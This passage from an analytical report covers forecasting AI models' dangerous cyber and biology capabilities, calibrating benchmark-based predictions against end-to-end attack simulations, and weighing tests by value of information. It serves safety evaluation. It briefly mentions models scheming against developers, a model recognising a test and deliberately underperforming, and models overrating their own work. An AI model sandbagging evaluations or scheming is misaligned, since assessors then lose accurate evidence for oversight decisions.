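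These figures probably overstate how well the method would predict an unfamiliar model's scores. When the researchers left out Claude Opus 4.6, for example, its close relative Opus 4.5 was still among the 13. Small errors are also easier to get when models have similar scores. The error was smallest on SWE-Bench Verified, at 2.1 points, but that benchmark also had the weakest agreement between predicted and actual rankings, with a correlation of 0.67. PACE relied heavily on visual puzzles to predict scores on this benchmark, which involves repairing software from text alone. The questions therefore seem to work partly by measuring general ability, without testing the steps of the task.

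In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by leaving out all of a developer's models at once. They predicted how well 15 models would handle banking tasks that involve customers, tools and company rules.

| Basis of the prediction | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| The other models' average score | 8.5 |
| Seven benchmark scores | 6.9 |
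| Benchmark scores and observed behaviour | 4.6 |

Using benchmark scores reduced the error by only about a fifth. Adding ratings of how well each model planned, chose actions and recovered from mistakes brought the reduction to almost half. But those ratings came from the same runs as the final scores, so nobody could have made this prediction in advance. The result still suggests that reading a few transcripts can reveal things that component scores don't measure.

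The prediction errors also differed between developers. Guo and colleagues used the benchmarks to predict how well each model would carry out the separate operations in a task. Claude models did better than predicted, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost 14 points worse. A correction based on one developer's models could therefore make predictions for another developer's models less accurate.

In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) forecast scores for January 2026, using models' release dates and users' ratings in a public chatbot comparison rather than component scores. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, it predicted 55% with a simple scaffold and 66% with the best scaffolds. According to *extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), Anthropic reported about 82% for Claude Opus 4.5 on a subset of these tasks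 by November 2025. The comparison is rough because of the subset and set-up, but the forecast was probably too low. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be, because their method ignored the growing benefit of letting models work for longer.

In biology, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues made the opposite mistake, overestimating how many novices would complete the core laboratory tasks.

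Models are also poor judges of their own work. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering projects, each model read the log of a finished run and forecast the run's score on hidden test cases. Every model's average forecast was too high, by 13 to 40 points. The researchers fixed their analysis plan before reading any forecasts, a practice that assessors of dangerous capabilities could copy.

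### Risk models that multiply attack steps

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) converts benchmark scores into estimates of real harm. It presents nine models of cyberattacks, covering espionage and crimes such as phishing and ransomware. Each model combines the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage they cause.

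Experts estimated the chance of success by looking at a benchmark task and imagining attackers with an AI system that could solve it. They then judged how likely the attackers would be to complete each step of the attack, given that they had completed the one before. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the chance of completing the whole attack without assuming that the steps are independent. The benchmarks were Cybench and BountyBench, the second of which uses real software flaws.

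Nine human experts made these judgements for one of the nine attacks. Language models playing the part of experts made them for the other eight, and one human expert checked the models' answers for implausible ones. The results suggested that the best AI systems of the time increased the total risk for seven of the nine attacks.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objectively verifiable data connect benchmark scores to these increases, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their approach developed from a pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes similar work on bioterrorism. In each case, experts estimate how the score relates to the harm.

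Assessors could test part of that link. If experts think a model that can solve a certain Cybench task has a 60% chance of getting from one step to the next, an assessor could run such a model on a cyber range and count how often it succeeds. That would check the estimated chance of success, but not the estimates of the number of attackers or the damage.

### What makes a correction fail

A correction fitted to older models can make predictions for a new generation worse than no correction would. Irregular's published results roughly illustrate this. In the table, each model's predicted success on CyScenarioBench is the product of its average scores for network attack, vulnerability research and evasion. This rule is crude because the individual tasks behind those scores are not steps in the scenarios.

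| Model | Prediction | Actual average success | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 31% | 0% | 31 points too high |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 33% | 0% | 33 points too high |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 27% | 14 points too high |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52% | 59% | 7 points too low |

An assessor who had learned from the first two models to subtract 32 points would have predicted 20% for GPT-6 Astra. The true figure was 59%, so the correction would have made a much more dangerous model look weak. RAND saw a similarly abrupt change when it reran its cyber challenges. In the original study, people using 2025 models almost never solved the harder challenges. In 2026, Claude Code with newer models solved each capture-the-flag challenge in under an hour.

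Changing the scaffold has a similar effect. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used results on some of a benchmark's tasks to predict agents' scores on the whole benchmark. With the best method of choosing tasks, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in scores when the data could include other agents with the same scaffold, but only 65% for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold. The predicted rankings were much less affected, with correlations of at least 0.90 throughout. An old correction may therefore still show which of two models is stronger after the scaffold changes, even if it no longer gives the right success rate. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) treats the model and the scaffold as separate influences on success, which may help predict results for untested combinations.

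Component scores become uninformative once they are saturated. Any formula based on AISI's longest narrow tasks would predict about the same result for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, even if one were much better at whole attacks. Assessors could use end-to-end runs to correct the average prediction, but the formula still wouldn't tell the models apart. They may also have to redo the correction often with new tests. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford that tests meant to last for years "are saturated in months".

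Scenarios chosen for convenience cause the problem described earlier, which is hard to repair afterwards. Wilson and colleagues describe statisticians who had a convenience sample of manufactured items and later took a random one. They estimated the selection bias along with everything else, which let them use both samples and get a more precise answer. But the data didn't show the direction of the bias, and without the random sample they would have had little to check it against.

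Using too few scenarios is just as serious a problem, and repeating the same ones many times helps less than it seems to. Suppose the prediction error varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.3, and random variation in each run adds a standard deviation of 0.4. An assessor who can do only 20 runs could divide them among scenarios in several ways.

| How the assessor uses 20 runs | Standard error of the correction |
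|---|---|
| 20 scenarios, one run each | 0.11 |
| 10 scenarios, two runs each | 0.13 |
| 2 scenarios, ten runs each | 0.23 |

With two scenarios, as AISI had in spring 2026, the correction could easily be wrong by 40 points. Even unlimited repeats would reduce the standard error only to 0.21.

### Choosing the runs and repeating them

Before running anything, the assessor should list every scenario, record a prediction for each, and fix the scaffold, budget and definition of success. The assessor should then group the scenarios by how the predictions are likely to fail, for example into short and long attacks, and pick scenarios to run at random from each group. In the earlier example, running five short and five long scenarios would show that the predictions were right for one group and about 0.40 too high for the other. The assessor could then correct the predictions for each group separately.

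Assessors may also want to run more of the scenarios whose outcomes are hardest to predict. This doesn't bias the result if they know each scenario's chance of selection and weight the errors to match, so that an error from a scenario twice as likely to be chosen counts half as much.

Ndzomga recommends running only the tasks solved in 30% to 70% of earlier attempts, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and still ranked agents well. This works well for comparing models but not for estimating success rates for a capability threshold. Prediction errors measured on moderately difficult scenarios may not apply to the hardest ones, where a first success matters most.

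The chosen runs also need to reach the endpoint. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes software that watches an agent, predicts whether it will succeed, then stops the run to save money and uses the prediction in the benchmark score. This may be useful for routine testing, but an assessor who did it in calibration runs would be correcting one set of predictions with another.

Ndzomga suggests running the full benchmark at the start, when checking for drift, and when models' abilities change substantially. For dangerous capabilities, an assessor should also recalibrate after changing the scaffold, the token budget or the component tasks, and as soon as component scores approach their maximum.

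Between full recalibrations, a few randomly drawn runs on each new model can reveal when the correction has stopped working. If the corrected prediction is 0.30 and the model succeeds in eight of ten scenarios, a success rate at least that high would occur by chance only about 0.2% of the time, so the old correction no longer applies. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent checks have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Merad and colleagues' software includes wider limits that keep the total risk of a false alarm fixed however often an assessor checks. But these limits take longer to detect a real change, and a false alarm only requires some extra runs, so an assessor worried about missing a dangerous model may prefer narrower limits.

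## Which design is worth running before a decision?

The design worth running is the one whose result is most likely to improve the decision, after allowing for the time and money it takes. Even an accurate test doesn't help with the decision if the developer would do the same thing whatever the result.

Decision theorists call the benefit of a test its value of information. *The Last Expectation* (2026) defines this as the expected fall in the cost of a decision when the decision-maker gets more information first. The test itself also costs something, so

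net value = expected loss without the test − expected loss with it − cost of the test

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information assuming that the decision-maker makes the best use of it. But people who misread a result can end up worse off than if they had never run the test.

Evaluators can't tell which design is worth running until someone has specified the decision. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends starting with the decision, then identifying the threats, the capabilities they require and the level at which those capabilities become dangerous. In practice, the link between an assessment and a decision can be hard to see. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, about whether its models could scheme against their developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's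 Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found it unclear whether the company had used the argument in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had meant it only as research. If it was only research, it had no value for that decision, even if the argument was sound.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous. The loss would be 100 units if it released a dangerous model without safeguards, 10 if it put safeguards on a safe model, and zero in the other two cases.

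Without a test, release has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20 and safeguards have an expected loss of 0.8 × 10 = 8, so safeguards are the better choice. A perfect test would cut the expected loss to zero, so no test can be worth more than 8. Release is better only if the chance of danger is below 1 in 11, or about 9.1%.

Now suppose the developer can run a component battery that catches 95% of dangerous models and clears 50% of safe ones.

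| Result of the battery | Model is dangerous | Model is safe | Chance of danger, given the result | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the model | 0.19 | 0.40 | 32% | Safeguards |
| Clears the model | 0.01 | 0.40 | 2.4% | Release |

The developer still expects to lose 0.01 × 100 = 1 from dangerous models that the battery clears and 0.40 × 10 = 4 from safe models that it flags. The total is 5, so the battery is worth 3 before its cost.

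An end-to-end run flags only 70% of dangerous models but clears 98% of safe ones. Missed models add 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6 to the expected loss, and false alarms add 0.8 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.16. The total of 6.16 is lower than with no test but higher than with the battery.

Doing the run after the battery has flagged the model does not change the decision, assuming the two tests' errors are independent once the model's true state is known. If the run fails, the chance of danger falls from 32% to 0.057 / (0.057 + 0.392), or 12.7%. That is still above the 9.1% threshold, so safeguards remain the better choice, as they do if the run succeeds. The expected loss therefore stays at 5. A developer who released the model because the run failed would raise the expected loss to 6.78.

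The run becomes useful if better elicitation raises its detection rate to 90%. If a model flagged by the battery then failed to complete the simulation, its chance of being dangerous would fall to 4.6%, low enough for release. The expected loss would be 2.98, made up of 1 from dangerous models that the battery misses, 1.9 from those that the run misses and 0.08 from safe models that both tests flag. Failure in the run can change what the developer should do with a flagged model only if the detection rate is above about 79%.

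### How the starting belief changes the answer

The next table gives the expected loss, excluding the cost of testing, for different initial chances that the model is dangerous. In the last column, the developer does a run only if the battery flags the model, and the run catches 90% of dangerous models.

| Chance of danger | No test | Battery | Run that catches 70% | Battery, then run that catches 90% |
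|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.00 (release) | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 10% | 9.00 (safeguards) | 5.00 | 3.18 | 1.54 |
| 20% | 8.00 (safeguards) | 5.00 | 6.16 | 2.98 |
| 40% | 6.00 (safeguards) | 5.00 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| 60% | 4.00 (safeguards) | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

If the model has a 2% chance of being dangerous before testing, the developer would release it without a test. A flag from the battery wouldn't change that decision, because the battery flags so many safe models that a flagged one still has only a 3.7% chance of being dangerous. A successful end-to-end run would raise the chance to 42%, so even the weaker run is worth doing. At 40%, the developer would apply safeguards by default and would need good evidence of safety to do otherwise, which the battery can provide but the weaker run can't. At 60%, none of these tests is worth running.

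Component task batteries tend to be useful for ruling out a dangerous capability, and end-to-end simulations for confirming one when the model succeeds. A model's failure in a simulation helps rule out the capability only if the set-up would probably have brought it out.

There are exceptions. A component test can rule a model in when the threshold is about a single skill, as one of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical is. A battery can't rule a model out if the model can get around the step it failed. Succeeding through a shortcut also isn't enough to rule a model in.

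The usual order of testing, in which only the models that batteries flag are simulated, also has an exception. In the 20% case, the run that catches 70% is useful if the battery has cleared the model, though not if it has flagged it. A success on a cleared model would raise the chance of danger from 2.4% to 47%, and the developer would add safeguards. Running the simulation on cleared models would therefore cut the expected loss from 5 to 4.38.

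### How good does a clean result have to be?

No published study appears to calculate the value of information for choosing between a component battery and an end-to-end run. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, comes closest with a rule for how strong a clean result must be. Let *L* be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let *O* be the odds of danger before the test. A clean result justifies release only if

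P(clean | dangerous) / P(clean | safe) ≤ 1 / (L × O)

In the invented example, L is 10 and the initial odds are 0.25, so the ratio can be at most 0.4. The battery's ratio is 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1, and the weaker run's is 0.30 / 0.98 = 0.31, so either can justify release by itself. After the battery flags the model, the odds rise to 0.475 and the limit falls to 0.21. Of the two runs, only the stronger one, with a ratio of 0.10, still meets that limit.

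The rule becomes very strict when the harm is catastrophic. If releasing a dangerous model did 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, the limit would be 0.04, and neither the battery nor the stronger run could justify release alone. Clean results from both could, because together they would reduce the chance of danger to about 0.25%. But this depends heavily on the two tests making independent errors. If the same poor scaffold made the run miss every dangerous model that the battery had missed, the second clean result would leave the chance at about 2.5%.

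Kaur also explains how to tell whether a failed run is evidence that a model lacks a capability. The evaluator runs the test on a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability, and measures how often the test detects it. According to Kaur, developers often build such models, but almost none report the detection rate. Even with a control, the measured rate may be too high for the model under test if that model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms.

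A few strong tests can be more informative than thousands of weak ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a testing campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If each benchmark prompt draws a harmful answer from a dangerous model one time in 1,000 and from an acceptable one half as often, one failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 prompts that draw no harmful answers. But a hundred prompts count as only one trial when an expert adapts each to the last answer, and a cyberattack with 500 steps also counts as one.

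Kaur treats the testing budget as a fixed limit, so the analysis doesn't show when a test costs more than it is worth. Kaur also leaves trials of human uplift for later work.

In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) study repeated testing as models improve. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10, set a threshold at 5, and ask how far models progress past it before a test detects the crossing. In their illustration, the expected delay is 0.5 steps of progress with a good set of tests and 1.5 steps with a set that detects danger at a quarter of the rate. The weaker set has just under a 10% chance of missing the crossing altogether. If testing becomes much poorer above level 6, that chance rises to 40%.

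Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near models' current ability and tests for more severe dangers. This is a good reason to build a hard range before the battery is saturated. However, they assume that tests never raise false alarms and that danger lies on one scale. The second assumption is doubtful for a model like GPT-6 Astra, which is weak at evasion but strong at whole attacks. Their analysis also leaves out the costs of harm and safeguards, so it can show which tests detect danger sooner but not which are worth running.

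### What could still change for GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI made its main decisions about GPT-6 Astra between early August and early September 2026. Some of the evidence arrived too late to affect those decisions, and some could hardly have affected them even if it had arrived earlier.

| Date | Evidence | What it could still change |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Preliminary internal tests and expert assessments | Security during development, and which internal work could continue |
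| 1 September | Benchmarks and expert-led attacks on hardened software | Whether to keep the August precautions, and who would get access |
| 3 September | Irregular's results, published in the system card | Confidence in the designation |
| 1 December | AISI's range | Current safeguards, later models, and what defenders do |

The August evidence was the least complete but probably the most valuable. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that expert assessments and a few days of results led the company to conclude that it could not rule out Critical. The company tightened security, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. If a missed danger does far more harm than a needless precaution, the evidence doesn't have to be conclusive to change the best choice.

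By 1 September, OpenAI was already taking many of the precautions that a Critical model requires. Another good score could support that decision but not change it much, especially a score on ExploitBench, where OpenAI suspected contamination. A poor result against the browser or the operating system might have mattered more, but it would have addressed only one of the two conditions for Critical. OpenAI would still have needed evidence about whole attacks before relaxing the precautions.

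The tests on real software were valuable mainly because they could settle the designation. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents, copies of the model that work on parts of a task. Astra first broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours, but experts found that the browser build lacked some of the public version's protections. OpenAI then had Astra adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The first result alone would have been much weaker evidence that the model could attack a hardened system. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

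The condition requires "many" successful targets, and two is too few. OpenAI had some evidence of breadth from Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 challenges based on the kinds of software its internal systems use. Astra solved ten and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown, but it's less clear that these programs count as hardened critical systems.

Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's test results. The difference may come from the targets or the set-up, since Irregular ran its tests without public internet access. Irregular's result could reasonably have lowered confidence that Astra can attack many hardened systems, but it could not disprove the browser attack.

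AISI's result on Zero Energy appeared three months after the release, too late to affect the September decisions. An earlier result would probably not have changed the designation either. Astra's success supported a designation already in place, and if Astra had failed, it would still have met the first condition through its exploits.

An earlier result might still have improved the safeguards. OpenAI's analysis of possible misuse covers whether Astra makes it easier to link the steps of an attack and keep an intrusion going, and the browser tests provide little evidence about that. If the range had been ready, OpenAI would have had time to use it, since Astra's median run took less than two days and OpenAI took 25 days to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm designation. Twelve runs would have cost about $5,000.

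The same range would have been more useful for a decision about Sol. In July, OpenAI placed Sol below Critical mainly because Sol had difficulty writing new exploits, so a successful end-to-end attack could have overturned that decision. Sol's later failure on Zero Energy is consistent with the decision but isn't conclusive.

The December result can still change other people's decisions. Constantin reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience, and AISI expects to test other developers' models. AISI now also has a positive control, because the Astra models' successes show that the range and set-up can bring out this ability. A later model's failure under the same conditions will be more informative than failures were before any model had succeeded.

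### Deadlines and the danger of the test

A test result that arrives after a decision is useful only if the decision can be changed. A developer that hosts its own model can add safeguards or restrict access after release, but no developer can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Tests before release are therefore worth more for open-weight models.

If a test would take too long, the developer can release with safeguards and remove them later if the result allows, which is often better than delaying the release or rushing the test. In the invented example, suppose the losses from needless safeguards and from harm are both spread evenly over ten months. Adding the stronger run after a positive battery reduces the expected loss by 2.02 if the result is available at release. If the run takes three months, its result can affect only the remaining seven, so the reduction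 falls to 1.41.

Tight deadlines also affect how people read results. Bova and colleagues warn that developers may dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then spend their effort justifying the dismissal. A weak end-to-end run after a positive battery could easily provide that justification, because it will probably fail and the failure will look reassuring. Agreeing beforehand on what decisions a failure would permit makes it harder to dismiss the warning this way.

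The risk of causing harm during a run reduces the run's value. In the example, the battery flags 59% of models, so the stronger run is worth 2.02 / 0.59, or about 3.4 units, each time the developer does it. A flagged model has a 32% chance of being dangerous. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of causing an incident during the run, and an incident does 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 1.6 units per run. The run would then be worth at most 1.8 units before accounting for computing, staff and delay. Better containment would lower the risk, but it might also lower the detection rate, and the run would be worth nothing if that rate fell below about 79%.

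### When to skip the test and adopt safeguards

A developer should skip a test if no plausible result would change its choice, or if the test costs more than the mistakes it could prevent. Both are more likely when safeguards are cheap. If the loss from needless safeguards is 2 units instead of 10, the expected loss without a test is only 1.6 units, which is the most that even a perfect test could be worth. The battery would be worth nothing, because a clean result would still leave a 2.4% chance of danger, which is too high for release.

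Anthropic did something similar with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below a threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on important tests than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, so Anthropic adopted the safeguards without settling whether the model needed them. It had started preparing them earlier, although Sonnet 3.7 did not require them. That preparation probably made the precaution easier to take, since Anthropic could otherwise have faced a delay. Several developers took precautions for similar reasons that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

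However, safeguards can take substantial resources. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring Astra's use of tools for signs of misalignment takes significant computing power. Safeguards also obstruct legitimate users for as long as they are in place, whereas a test uses resources only once. Even if a test can't change what happens to the current model, it may still provide a positive control for the next one or show which safeguards work best.

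Once a developer has adopted safeguards for one threshold, tests for the next threshold become more useful. OpenAI already treats its strongest models as High in biology, so another result at that level changes nothing, and it is considering retiring some of the tests. It has added three tests for Critical, the next level, and kept a fourth. In all four, the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished. Astra fell below OpenAI's provisional threshold on each test. Its closest result was 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.

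These component tests are meant to rule out a capability. In one, the model must predict how changes to a well-studied protein affect its function, after seeing the results for about half of the changes. OpenAI points out that this task is more constrained than designing something new, so a poor score may be a sign that the model lacks the harder skill too. That reasoning is sound if the harder skill depends on the easier one. But if nobody has a model known to be Critical in biology, OpenAI has no positive control and can't measure how often the tests would catch such a model.

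### Ordering the tests before a release

Developers usually start with tests that require few resources. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, begins with preliminary evaluations of this kind. OpenAI relies on automated tests because it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

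In the invented example, at a 2% chance of danger, the battery has no value by itself but works well as a filter. Doing the stronger run only on flagged models roughly halves the number of runs, with almost the same expected loss as doing it on every model. At a 20% chance, the expected loss is 2.98 with the battery first and 2.16 if every model gets the run, because the battery wrongly clears some dangerous models. Filtering avoids 41% of the runs, so even if the battery is free, filtering is worthwhile only if each run costs more than about 2 units.

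*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that ethics or cost may rule out an end-to-end simulation. Developers also can't test constantly, so they set a safety buffer, a margin in time or computing power, and look for component results showing that the model is still at least that far below the threshold. The buffer lets them begin a slow test or prepare safeguards before either becomes urgent. It has to be larger when progress is fast, and larger still if the only end-to-end simulation takes months.

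A developer that follows this order also needs a rule for when to stop. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes testing until an upper limit on the chance of meeting a new kind of failure falls below a level chosen in advance. The limit remains valid whenever testing stops, so the developer can check it after every test without increasing the risk of stopping too early. This method suits batteries much better than full runs because it requires many cases. Even a simple test of fixed size needs about 300 independent cases without a new failure to show with 95% confidence that the chance of one is below 1%. Few assessors could complete 300 end-to-end runs, let alone on 300 different networks.
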